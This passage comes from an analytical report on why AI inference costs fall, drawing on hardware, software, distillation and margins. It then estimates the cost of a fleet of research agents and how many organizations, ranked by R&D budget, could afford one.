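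Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the chips must fetch the large model's parameters. A small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Each accepted guess saves a pass. Epoch AI estimates a gain of about 3-fold in the generating stage but only 1.6-fold to 2-fold overall, because the technique doesn't help with reading prompts. It also stops helping once the batch is so large that arithmetic is the bottleneck, so the combined gain from speculative decoding and batching is not simply the product of the two.

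Reading prompts and generating text place different demands on a chip, which operators can exploit in two ways. They can process pieces of new prompts while generation is waiting for memory. In the 870-user example, this overlap cuts the time for both stages from 2.2 seconds to 1.3. Or they can give each stage its own group of chips and send the cached results from one group to the other. Quilici and colleagues found that Nvidia's most competitive setups for DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on this separation. On AMD's MI355X chips, it helped slightly under heavy load but hurt performance when users wanted fast replies, so having the right hardware is not enough.

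### Fewer tokens per answer

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The number of tokens fell 8.6-fold, but GPT-5.2's tokens were nearly three times as expensive, so the cost fell only about 3-fold, equivalent to about 5-fold a year.

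Some of the shortening is deliberate. Developers can train models to reason more concisely, and Anthropic made Claude's reasoning much less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. Models also seem to be getting better at reasoning within a single pass, without writing the steps down. That may require larger models, which would help explain why the shorter answer cost more per token.

Across the whole market, however, Zhu finds that reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. Buyers have been moving to models that reason for longer, presumably because they want better answers. A buyer who needs only last year's score can still pay less by choosing a newer model at a low reasoning setting, as in the FrontierMath example.

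### Better chips

Chip makers usually advertise arithmetic speed, in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). That is a poor guide to the cost of running agents if memory traffic limits them. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study, found that chips' arithmetic speed was doubling every 2.3 years and their memory bandwidth only every 4.1 years. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total memory bandwidth for AI is now growing faster than its total arithmetic capacity, at 4.1-fold a year compared with 3.4-fold.

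To deal with this, Li (2026) introduced the Inference Performance Index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. The index compares chips on memory and chip-to-chip communication as well as FLOP/s, and expresses the result as an equivalent number of Nvidia GB300s. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined the index with chip sales and found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A unit of computing capacity therefore became about 1.8 times as good at running agents.

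The 4.6 figure measures total capacity, so it shouldn't be used as a rate of price decline. Buying twice as many of the same chips would double capacity without making tokens any cheaper. The 1.8 figure isn't a rate of price decline either, because it leaves out what the better chips cost.

The comparison by Quilici and colleagues is more useful for cost. On the open-weight model Qwen3.5, Nvidia's B300 running at 4 bits delivered 12 times as much performance per dollar as the H100, a chip about three years older, or about a 2.3-fold gain per year. But the H100 has no 4-bit arithmetic, and engineers have put more effort into tuning current software for newer chips, so some of the 12-fold gain comes from quantization and serving software. Because these categories overlap with hardware, the price decline doesn't divide neatly among them.

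### Splitting the 5.3-fold decline

Gundlach and colleagues attempt such a split for GPQA Diamond. They attribute the gap between the overall decline of 5.3-fold a year and the open-weight decline of 4.6-fold to shrinking profit margins on closed models. They then take out a hardware term, and what remains is software, in a broad sense that includes distillation and better training data:

- margins: 5.315 / 4.602 = 1.15
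- hardware: 1 / 0.7 = 1.43
- software: 4.602 × 0.7 = 3.22

These factors multiply to 5.3. Software accounts for 70% of the decline, hardware for 21% and margins for 9%, measured in logarithms so that the shares add up.

The hardware term looks like a slip. Gundlach and colleagues divide by 1.43 because they assume the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30% a year. But their source, Rahman (2024), finds in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* that a dollar buys about 30% more performance each year. At that rate, the same performance costs 1/1.3 as much a year later, or 77 cents on the dollar instead of 70. The hardware term should then be 1.3, which raises the software term to 4.602 / 1.3 = 3.5.

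Newer data support the larger hardware term. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, allowing for inflation, and delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That makes it about 37 times as cost-effective, a gain of 1.5-fold a year over nine years. This rate would put the software term at 3.1. A comparison of two chips is cruder than a fitted trend, and the two sources may not measure performance in the same way. Still, 3.2 lies between the two results, so there is no good reason to change the low value of *d*.

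The margin term is the least certain of the three. The 90% intervals for the overall and open-weight declines largely overlap, so the difference between the two rates may be noise. The same division gives 2.5 on AIME instead of 1.15, and margins are unlikely to have shrunk 2.5-fold a year on mathematics and hardly at all on science. A closed developer with a better unpublished method could also cut its prices faster than open-weight hosts can, and the split would wrongly count that as a falling margin. However, the sudden price drop among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond did not appear among the open-weight ones, which is some direct evidence of competition.

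The software term depends on counting only models that beat earlier ones on score or cost. Without that filter, open-weight prices on GPQA Diamond fell 1.2-fold a year, less than better chips alone should have produced. So 3.2 is reasonable for a buyer who always switches to the best deal but much too high for other buyers.

Gundlach and colleagues also describe their software estimate of 3.2-fold a year as similar to a result from Saad-Falcon and colleagues, who measured a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency after controlling for hardware. But that gain covers the two years from 2023 to 2025, which is about 1.8-fold a year, and it concerns models small enough to run locally. The result is better read as a warning that software progress may be slower for small models, not as confirmation of the 3.2-fold estimate.

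### Who gets each saving

| Saving | Who gets it | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation from an open-weight model | Anyone | Chips to train the smaller model |
| Quantization and mixture-of-experts designs | Anyone | A good open-weight model that uses them |
| Published serving methods | Anyone | Enough simultaneous work to fill the batches |
| Better chips on general sale | Anyone who can buy or rent them | Supply |
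| Shorter reasoning in a closed model | Its customers | The price per token not rising as much |
| Lower margins on a closed model | Its customers | Competition between sellers |
| Custom chips | The developer, plus any large buyers it sells to | The developer's willingness to sell |
| Unpublished methods | The developer | Rivals not finding them |

Outsiders can distill an open-weight model without anyone's cooperation, but developers of closed models try to stop outsiders from distilling theirs. Large mixture-of-experts models also need a lot of hardware to produce even one token. Quilici and colleagues point out that Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, is too big for one B200 server.

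An organization with only ten agents would leave most of a rack idle if it ran its own. It would probably do better to buy tokens from a hosting company, which can combine many customers' work into full batches. A group as large as the example fleet should be able to fill its own racks, so scale matters less for the organizations in this estimate than for ordinary users.

Serving methods spread quickly. Within its first months, the AgentX benchmark prompted more than 70 improvements to serving projects, including the open-source programs vLLM and SGLang. One set of changes to vLLM in August 2026 moved Nvidia's B200 ahead of AMD's MI355X in performance per dollar on DeepSeek V4 Pro. Anyone running vLLM could get the faster version by updating.

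But a company can also stay well ahead of the public software. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) describes a serving engine that the company's AI system, Maxwell, produced for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The engine reached three times vLLM's peak throughput on the same B200 chips. doubleAI was reporting on its own product and covered only one model, though it used the public AgentX benchmark. It planned to offer the service through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, so customers might share the saving, depending on what doubleAI charges.

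If a small company can get a 3-fold advantage this way, a leading AI developer with far more engineers could plausibly have one too. Outsiders would not know, because the developer's list prices need not follow its costs. At *d* = 5, a 3-fold advantage equals about eight months of price decline.

It used to be clearer that developers kept the savings from their custom chips. Google designs its own chips, called TPUs. In an 8-bit comparison on Qwen 3.5, they delivered up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300, according to *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026). Google now sells TPUs to outside customers, but *The Iron(wood) Throne* names only Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Most other organizations buy or rent Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI notes are a worse deal than some custom chips because of Nvidia's relatively high margin. The advantage has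 therefore spread to a few very large companies, which does little for the hundreds of other organizations that might want to run research agents.

### Where the savings run out

Below some size, a model is probably too small to be a capable general agent however well its developer distills it, as Epoch AI argues. DeepSeek's distilled models show what approaching that limit might look like. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 69.7% on AIME, close to the 32-billion model's 72.6%, but the 7-billion model scored 55.5% and the 1.5-billion model 28.9%. The limit is likely to be higher for research agents than for competition mathematics, because an agent has to cope with unfamiliar software and notice its own mistakes, and heavily distilled models tend to be brittle. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that the individual experts in a mixture-of-experts model have a similar minimum size, which would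 limit how finely a developer can divide such a model.

Quantization has already halved the memory a model needs twice, by going from 16 bits to 4, and can halve it at most twice more. Those halvings will be harder because a 4-bit number can take 16 values, while a 2-bit number can take only four and a 1-bit number only two. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024) that quantizing a finished model does more damage when the model was trained on more data. This especially affects small models, because developers often train them on a lot of data to make up for their size.

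The chip limits how much serving software can save. Real systems reach 65% of a chip's rated arithmetic speed and 30% of its rated memory bandwidth, so perfect software would gain at most a factor of 1.5 where arithmetic is the bottleneck and 3.3 where memory is. doubleAI estimates that its engine is already within about 10% of the maximum for that model and chip when running 64 to 256 agents. Savings beyond the chip's limit would have to come from changing the model or the chip.

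A seller can cut its price by shrinking its margin only until the price equals its costs. If it charges five times its costs, it can cut the price 5-fold, which would take more than 11 years at the 1.15-fold annual rate from GPQA Diamond and less than two at the 2.5-fold rate from AIME. Margins can also rise again. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens has been growing roughly 10-fold a year, against 3.4-fold for the capacity to produce them, and expects a shortage to push up the price of the best models. Running agents could then become more expensive for customers even as it became cheaper for sellers.

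Electricity is the most physical of these limits, and current prices are still far above it. Suppose the GB200 rack in Epoch AI's example draws 130 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 400,000 tokens a second, the electricity costs about 0.9 cents per million output tokens, including the work of reading the prompts. The same mix of input and output costs about $1.40 at the April 2026 price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the cheaper open-weight models. The electricity needed is also falling, since leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year (Rahman, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*). Buying the chips costs far more than powering them, so chip prices are likely to limit the fall before electricity does.

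The decline will not necessarily stop soon. Several of these techniques are only a few years old, and researchers may well find others. But if software progress stopped and only chips kept improving, at around 1.4-fold a year, the number of organizations able to pay would take nearly 14 years to grow 100-fold with *α* at 1, compared with 2.9 years at *d* = 5.

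## Costing a fleet of research agents

Before pricing research agents, an analyst has to specify what the agents must be able to do. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI points out that researchers have no agreed way to measure this. Each leading developer reports different statistics, and it is unclear whether those statistics matter most.

### What counts as research ability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task a model can handle. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of software and research tasks, then has a model attempt the same tasks. METR fits a curve to the model's success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with an eight-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. According to Tadepalli, the horizon of the best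 models has doubled every four to seven months.

A time horizon doesn't include the cost of the attempts. Measuring it also requires tasks that the best models fail, which are getting scarce. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

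OpenAI counts successes on its researchers' own work. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). These figures cover only the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to hand over. The task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) notes, whereas METR uses measured times. For its September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge success and excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes. If those sessions were mostly failures, the September rates are too high.

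OpenAI's figures can be roughly converted to METR's scale. The calculation uses the middle of each band, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and converts the success rates to log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are zero at 50%. The log-odds for October are −0.16 and −0.62, a drop of 0.46 per doubling of task length. Extending the line back to zero gives a horizon of about 2.2 hours. The same method gives about 50 minutes for March. These horizons imply a doubling time of about five months, which is in line with METR's trend, although two points are very few for fitting a line.

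A horizon of 2.2 hours, however, is less than half the lower bound of METR's range for Opus 4.6, a model that was eight months old by then. Naam (2026) similarly observes in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that OpenAI's models needed human help on much shorter research tasks than coding benchmarks had led him to expect. Unlike most benchmark tasks, real research tasks involve vague goals and unfamiliar internal code, so a cheap model that matches today's agents on a benchmark may not match them in real research.

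Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of all its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, under human supervision. According to The Rundown AI, the index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Unlike OpenAI's success rate, it covers work that nobody delegates, but it doesn't measure how much supervision the tasks took or how much faster they went. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74% at their old speed, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

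METR tried to measure the speedup directly and found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably caused most of the acceleration. AI assistance could have done so even though 1.9 is more than 1.35, because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead. However, METR had no controlled experiment to rely on, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

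Epoch AI has built a benchmark, InnovationEval, to test whether models can automate AI research. Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the short answer in October was "not yet".

OpenAI's success rate is the most useful of these measures for costing a fleet, because OpenAI also published its researchers' spending on agents for the same month. The standard for the example fleet is therefore what those agents achieved in October, when they finished 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without help. A cheaper model counts as a replacement only if it can do equally well on similar work.

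### From the price of an attempt to the cost of a result

An agent that fails still uses tokens. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, therefore divide the cost of an attempt, *c*, by the probability that it succeeds, *p*:

cost per completed task = *c* / *p*

If one attempt in four succeeds, a buyer pays for four attempts on average to get one correct answer. Erol and colleagues looked for the cheapest way to get a correct answer, counting a human expert as one of the options. Small models were cheapest for basic arithmetic problems, large models for questions that need a lot of knowledge, and reasoning models for hard quantitative problems, despite their higher prices. The cost of solving the hard quantitative problems had roughly halved every few months. Techniques that spend more tokens on each answer, such as taking a majority vote over several attempts, rarely improved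 accuracy enough to justify their cost.

Suppose a strong model costs $100 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while a cheap one costs $10 and succeeds 30% of the time. On average, a completed task costs $167 with the strong model and $33 with the cheap one. The cheap model costs a tenth as much per attempt but a fifth as much per completed task, because it needs twice as many attempts.

Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. If checking costs *k* per attempt, the cost per completed task becomes (*c* + *k*) / *p*. If a researcher whose time is worth $300 an hour spends ten minutes checking each attempt, *k* is $50. The strong model then costs $250 per completed task and the cheap one $200, so the saving from using the cheap model shrinks from 80% to 20%. If checking costs more than $80 per attempt, the strong model costs less per completed task.

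Checking also slows the fall in the cost per completed task over time. If the strong model's price falls 13-fold in a year and its success rate stays the same, then with $50 of checking per attempt, the cost per completed task falls 2.6-fold, from $250 to $96. Another 13-fold price cut only lowers it to $84. For the cost per task to fall as fast as token prices, the cost of checking would have to fall too, which means that agents would have to do most of it reliably. Some results are easy to check, such as whether a training run is faster, but an expert may need days to assess a claim about why a method works.

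The formula assumes that every attempt has the same independent chance of success. Success rates vary between tasks, and using an average rate can greatly underestimate the cost. OpenAI's agents have success rates of 79% on training-run checks and 25% on inference coding. At $100 an attempt, a success costs $127 for the checks and $400 for the coding, or $263 on average. Dividing $100 by the average success rate of 52% gives only $192. Some tasks are also beyond a model however often it tries, so an organization can't always make up for a weaker model by buying more attempts. Naam finds that adding agents speeds up many problems, but that the gains on harder ones often diminish very quickly.

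Higher success rates can also lower the cost per completed task, even if prices don't change. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which would have halved the cost per completed task if the cost per attempt had stayed constant. Whether that cost did halve is unknown, because researchers were also using far more tokens.

### The fleet by spending

The example fleet costs $600 million a year. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of agents a day at list prices, which comes to $600,000 over 250 working days, and the fleet serves 1,000 researchers at that rate. The estimate uses list prices because an outsider would have to pay them for the same use, whereas OpenAI pays only the cost of the computing.

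The cost estimate depends heavily on the month used. In mid-August the median was a little over $600 a day, which would have put the fleet's cost at about $150 million. Use then doubled twice in roughly two months, in line with the monthly doubling that Emberson found. A forecast that starts from the August figure will therefore predict costs a quarter as high as one that starts from October, even if both assume the same price decline.

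The $600 million also understates what 1,000 real OpenAI researchers use, because a few people use far more than the median. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen. In August, the top tenth started at about $7,000 a day, more than 11 times the median. If use followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for spending data, the August average would have been about six times the median, so the bill for 1,000 people could easily be in the billions. The example fleet represents typical use, and OpenAI counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

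OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. On a team of ten, the six remaining people would use $14,400 of agents a day at the October median, or $600,000 a year each. The agents would therefore cost $3,600 a day, or $900,000 a year, for each of the four colleagues they replaced. An AI company that pays its researchers close to that might accept the trade at list prices. A university or an ordinary company would do better to hire people. The answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that for many organizations the fleet is poor value today as well as too expensive.

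### The fleet by hardware

The other route starts from chips. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use it to estimate how many agents the world could run. They begin with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory for 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this fast memory limits AI chip production. From these shipments they calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's GB300, and multiply that by the number of agents one chip can run at once. They count one continuously running session as one agent.

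The number of agents the chips could run depends heavily on the model. Stewart reports that they could run 30 to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5, up to about 170 million on other frontier models, and 1.9 billion on DeepSeek's open-weight V4 Pro. Working day and night, the agents on frontier models would supply as many hours as 140 to 720 million full-time employees. Slow data center construction could delay this.

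Costing a single fleet means working in the other direction, from agents to chips. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays (45.6 hours) per researcher per day. At that rate, 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use 11.4 million agent-hours, equivalent to about 1,300 agents running continuously.

One GB200 chip in a rack of 72 can hold about 25 agents running Kimi K2.6, the open-weight model in Epoch AI's serving example. An agent with a 200,000-token history needs about 7 GB of memory, so 25 of them take 175 GB. Each chip also holds about 7 GB of the model's parameters, which brings the total to 182 GB of the 186 GB available. To write one more token for each agent, the chip has to read all 182 GB. At 30% of its rated 8 terabytes a second, this takes about 76 milliseconds, so each agent writes about 13 tokens a second. That is slow, but fast enough for an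 agent that works overnight.

We assume that a chip rents for $5 an hour and that agents use half its capacity on average, since demand is uneven and agents often wait for their tools. An agent-hour then costs $5 / (25 × 0.5), or 40 cents. The whole fleet needs about 104 chips, or a rack and a half, and costs $4.6 million a year. Doubling the rent would double this bill, and raising utilization to 75% would cut it by a third. If the agents had to write four times as fast, a chip could serve only about five, and the bill would rise to around $23 million.

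Prices for hosted open-weight models give a similar result. In the coding sessions that Quilici and colleagues replayed, a typical request contained 88,000 tokens and the reply 413. An agent that sends such a request every 30 seconds submits about 10.6 million tokens an hour. At the April 2026 price of DeepSeek V4 Flash, this costs $1.49 an hour, or $17 million a year for the fleet, even without a discount for cached text. A 90% discount on the 95% of the text that comes from the cache lowers the cost to about 23 cents an hour, or $2.6 million a year for the fleet.

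### Why the two bills differ 130-fold

The fleet costs $600 million when estimated from spending and $4.6 million when estimated from hardware. Most of the difference comes from the choice of model. By Epoch AI's estimate, the chips that run one Fable 5 agent could run 32 to 63 agents on V4 Pro, which is a large mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K2.6. OpenAI's best models probably need an amount of hardware closer to Fable 5's than to V4 Pro's. The remaining factor of two to four comes from the seller's markup, faster service and errors in the assumptions.

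Li and Bye's revenue estimate provides a check on the higher cost estimate. They calculate that if a fifth of the projected capacity served customers at current list prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The top of that range is about twice the bottom, as in the range for Fable 5 agents, so the estimate presumably refers to them. A fifth of 30 million agents is 6 million, which together work 53 billion hours a year, so $2.6 trillion in revenue works out to about $50 an hour. The upper ends of the two ranges give the same price. At $50 an hour, the fleet's 11.4 million hours would cost $570 million, close to the $600 million estimated from spending.

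The match is partly luck, because the $2,400 is a median and the 5.7 workdays are an average, which the heaviest users pull up. A median researcher probably runs agents for fewer hours and pays more per hour. In that case the fleet needs fewer than 104 chips, and the two bills differ by more than a factor of 130.

For $4.6 million in hardware, an outsider could run agents for as many hours as OpenAI's fleet, but the agents would be weaker. An open-weight agent that finished a quarter as many tasks would need four times as many attempts, someone would have to check them all, and the agent still might never finish the hardest tasks. The hardware figure is better read as the cost of the fleet if an open-weight model of about Kimi K2.6's size became as good as OpenAI's October agents.

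### Two years ahead

Projecting the $600 million forward requires only the annual price factors chosen earlier. The projection for experiments, in the last two rows, uses the slower rate of chip improvement, about 1.4-fold a year.

| Yearly bill | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, *d* = 13 | $600 million | $46 million | $3.6 million |
| Agents, *d* = 5 | $600 million | $120 million | $24 million |
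| Agents, *d* = 3.2 | $600 million | $188 million | $59 million |
| Experiments, starting small | $100 million | $71 million | $51 million |
| Experiments, starting large | $600 million | $429 million | $306 million |

The hardware figure helps show what each projection for the agents would require. After two years at *d* = 13, the fleet would cost less than running the same hours on Kimi K2.6 costs today. For that to happen, a model at least as cheap to run as Kimi K2.6 would have to match OpenAI's October agents by late 2028, or chips and serving would have to improve enough to make up the difference. That would be difficult, but not absurd given how quickly small models have caught up on benchmarks. The fleet's cost would fall to $4.6 million after three years at *d* = 5, and after a little over four years at *d* = 3.2.

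The projected bills cover only tokens at list price, not the 1,000 people who assign the agents' tasks and check the results. At $300,000 each, those people would cost $300 million a year, and their pay will not fall 13-fold. The projections therefore cover an organization's whole bill only if agents come to need much less supervision than they do now.

### The chips that experiments need

AI research also needs chips to train and test models. Without them, a fleet of agents can't run experiments and is limited to work such as writing code and analyzing old results. Tadepalli's model deliberately counts only the chips that run the agents, but he notes that experiments could be a strong complement to research labor, so that having too few of them would limit what the agents can achieve.

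The evidence from OpenAI points the same way. According to Naam, the company's token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. Something other than the supply of agents was limiting the research, possibly chips, good ideas or people's time. OpenAI names computing as a limit that may become more important as others ease.

OpenAI's researchers also seem to use any chips they can get. In August, the company restricted experiments with its Astra models for security reasons. Within a week, the number of chips assigned to those models fell by 59% in the training work the company analyzed. Other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

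No developer has published what the experiments behind a fleet like this one cost, so the table assumes two starting points, $100 million and $600 million a year. At $5 per chip-hour, $100 million rents about 2,300 chips, or little more than two per researcher, which is very few for people working on large models. At the same rate, $600 million rents about 14 chips per researcher. Even that may be too low, because agents with free access to chips can easily spend several times as much on experiments as on tokens.

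Even the small allowance for experiments, which starts at $100 million, overtakes the cost of the agents after about 10 months at *d* = 13, 17 months at *d* = 5 and 26 months at *d* = 3.2. After two years, experiments make up 93%, 68% and 47% of the combined bill. If experiments start at $600 million, the price of tokens has little effect on the combined bill after two years, which is $310 million at *d* = 13 and $365 million at *d* = 3.2.

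At *d* = 13, the cost of the agents alone falls by a factor of 100 in 1.8 years. The combined cost of agents and experiments takes about 8 years to fall that far with the small allowance and almost 12 with the large one.

Those waits are probably overestimates, because experiments can get cheaper for reasons other than better chips. A more efficient training method lets a researcher answer the same question with a smaller run, and skilled agents might waste fewer runs. If experiment costs fell 3-fold a year instead of 1.4-fold, the wait with the large allowance would be less than 4 years. But some results only show up in large models, and experiments tend to need to be larger to be convincing as frontier models grow. An outsider who wants to repeat last year's research benefits from every saving, but competing with the leaders requires paying for experiments at their current scale.

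## Counting the organizations that can pay

Research budgets are very unequal. *The 2024 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* (Nindl, Napolitano and colleagues, 2024) ranks the 2,000 companies that spent the most on research and development (R&D) in 2023. Alphabet ranked first with €39.8 billion, about 600 times the €67 million spent by the company in last place. The top 50 accounted for 40% of the total. As the price of a fleet of agents falls, this inequality determines how quickly the number of organizations able to pay for one grows.

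### From a price to a waiting time

The upper end of a distribution like this often follows a power law, which means the number of organizations with a budget of at least *B* is proportional to *B*^(−*α*), where *α* is the budget exponent.

An organization that will spend a share *s* of its budget on agents can pay a yearly bill of *C* if its budget is at least *C*/*s*. The number able to pay is therefore

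*N*(*C*) = *K* × (*C*/*s*)^(−*α*)

where *K* is a constant that depends on how many organizations there are. If the price falls from *C*₁ to *C*₂, both *K* and *s* cancel out of the ratio:

*N*₂/*N*₁ = (*C*₁/*C*₂)^*α*

Putting *d*^*t*, the price drop after *t* years, in place of *C*₁/*C*₂ and taking logarithms gives the waiting time used so far:

*t* = ln(*N*₂/*N*₁) / (*α* ln *d*)

The share of the budget affects how many organizations can pay today, but not how quickly that number multiplies. For growth from 5 organizations to 500, the formula gives these waits:

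| Budget exponent | *d* = 13 | *d* = 5 | *d* = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *α* = 1 | 1.8 years | 2.9 years | 4.0 years |
| *α* = 0.7 | 2.6 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |

At *α* = 0.7, a tenth of the price means only five times as many organizations, so every wait is about 40% longer.

The table assumes that prices fall at a steady rate. Suppose instead that the annual rate of decline slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold over a level's first two years, in line with the slowdown that Roodman and Bye found, and that the logarithm of the rate falls linearly. Over this period, the natural logarithm of the total price drop after *t* years is 4.32*t* − 0.69*t*². It reaches ln 100, or 4.61, after about 1.4 years, so at *α* = 1 the number of organizations grows 100-fold in that time.

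The wait is that short only when counted from the time the level is new. If the level is a year old, the wait is 2.5 years, and if it is two years old, 3.0 years. The example fleet uses October 2026 agents, so the short wait could apply to it if prices for long agent jobs fall in the same way as prices for benchmark answers. With *α* at 0.7, the wait is 2.5 years even for a new level, barely less than with a constant *d* of 13, because the fast early price decline ends before the number of organizations that can pay has grown 100-fold.

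### What research budgets say about *α*

The ranks and budgets of two companies are enough to estimate *α* for the range between them:

*α* = ln(*r*₂/*r*₁) / ln(*B*₁/*B*₂)

BMW ranked 23rd on the Scoreboard and the Chinese carmaker BYD ranked 46th. Their 2023 research budgets were €7.6 billion and €4.6 billion, according to Science|Business' *EU private R&D spending ticks up, but still trails the US*. From BMW to BYD, the rank number doubles and the budget falls by a factor of 1.65, so *α* is about 1.4. The same calculation for BYD and the company in 2,000th place gives 0.9.

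A constant *α* of 0.9 does not fit the lower range very well. It implies that the companies below the top 50 spent about €620 billion in total, but they spent €754 billion, so the middle of the list must contain larger budgets than a pure power law predicts. A curve that bends enough to match the total has an *α* of about 1.2 near BYD's budget, falling to 0.7 near €67 million. Extended down to €53 million, it predicts about 2,360 companies with budgets above that level. The Joint Research Centre's *The 2023 EU Industrial R&D Investment Scoreboard* listed 2,500 such companies for 2022, so the curve may be a little low there.

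Among smaller companies, *α* seems to be lower still. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Domestic R&D paid for and performed by the company* sorts US companies by the size of their research programs. In 2023, programs of $1 million to $10 million totaled $31.3 billion, and those of $10 million to $50 million totaled $46.9 billion. Under a power law, companies with budgets between *a* and *b* spend a total proportional to *b*^(1−*α*) − *a*^(1−*α*). The ratio of the two totals fits an *α* of 0.6.

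The distribution of spending across individual research groups shows a similar bend. *The Potential for an Innovation Winter* (2026) examined research spending per investigator at Boston University and found a power law among the biggest spenders. The distribution was flatter at the lower end, where it looked lognormal, meaning the logarithms of the budgets follow a bell curve.

It is therefore risky to estimate *α* from the best-known companies and apply it to everyone else. Extending the *α* of 1.4 between BMW and BYD down to €67 million would predict about 17,000 companies instead of 2,000.

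### Dozens of companies can already pay

The counts below show how many companies could pay each yearly bill with 5%, 10% or 25% of their research budget. They use the 2023 Scoreboard budgets, converted at $1.10 to the euro. Counts for budgets above BYD's come from interpolating between companies with known ranks, and the others come from the curve. Counts above 2,000 are extrapolations.

| Yearly bill | 5% of budget | 10% of budget | 25% of budget |
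|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 14 | 36 | 110 |
| $60 million | 210 | 390 | 830 |
| $6 million | 1,400 | 2,300 | 4,000 |

At 10%, the first tenfold price cut multiplies the number of companies that can pay by 11, and the second multiplies it by 6. An *α* of about 1 fits the first cut, and about 0.77 fits the second.

About 36 companies could pay the full $600 million today with a tenth of their research budgets, and more than 100 could with a quarter. Including Amazon would add one company to every column. Nindl and colleagues left it out because its accounts do not separate research from infrastructure, but their lowest estimate of its research spending, €39.6 billion, is far above the threshold for any column.

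Price is therefore not the main barrier for the largest companies. If only five organizations run fleets like this, about thirty others could afford one but don't have it. They may not want one, may not have the people to use it, or may be unable to buy the right models or enough chips, and a lower price would not necessarily change any of that.

This is a problem for the five-to-500 calculation. The formula counts organizations that are able to pay, and five is at best the number that do. Starting from the 36 that could pay at 10%, the number has to grow only 14-fold to reach 500, which takes much less time. The 500th company on the curve has a research budget of about $450 million, which gives these waits:

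| Share of budget | Price at which 500 companies can pay | *d* = 13 | *d* = 5 | *d* = 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $23 million | 1.3 years | 2.0 years | 2.8 years |
| 10% | $45 million | 1.0 year | 1.6 years | 2.2 years |
| 25% | $113 million | 0.7 years | 1.0 year | 1.4 years |

A separate ranking by the accounting firm EY matches the curve well for the largest budgets but less well for smaller ones. EY's *Companies worldwide increase their spending on Research and Development* (2025) gives 2024 budgets of €9.3 billion for Novartis in 18th place and €1.8 billion for Nestlé in 128th. Interpolating between them puts about 100 companies above $2.4 billion, the budget a company needs to pay $600 million if it spends 25%, and the curve gives nearly the same number. But EY ranks the elevator maker Schindler 453rd with €194 million, while the curve puts roughly twice as many companies at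 or above that budget.

EY's list excludes banks, insurers and companies that are not publicly traded, which explains some of the difference. It probably misses other companies, because its lower ranks are hard to reconcile with the Scoreboard's total. If EY's list were complete, the price would have to fall to about $21 million before 450 companies could pay it with 10% of their budgets. At *d* = 5, that would take two years instead of a year and a half, so even a large error in the ranking changes the date by only about six months.

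### Universities, public laboratories and startups

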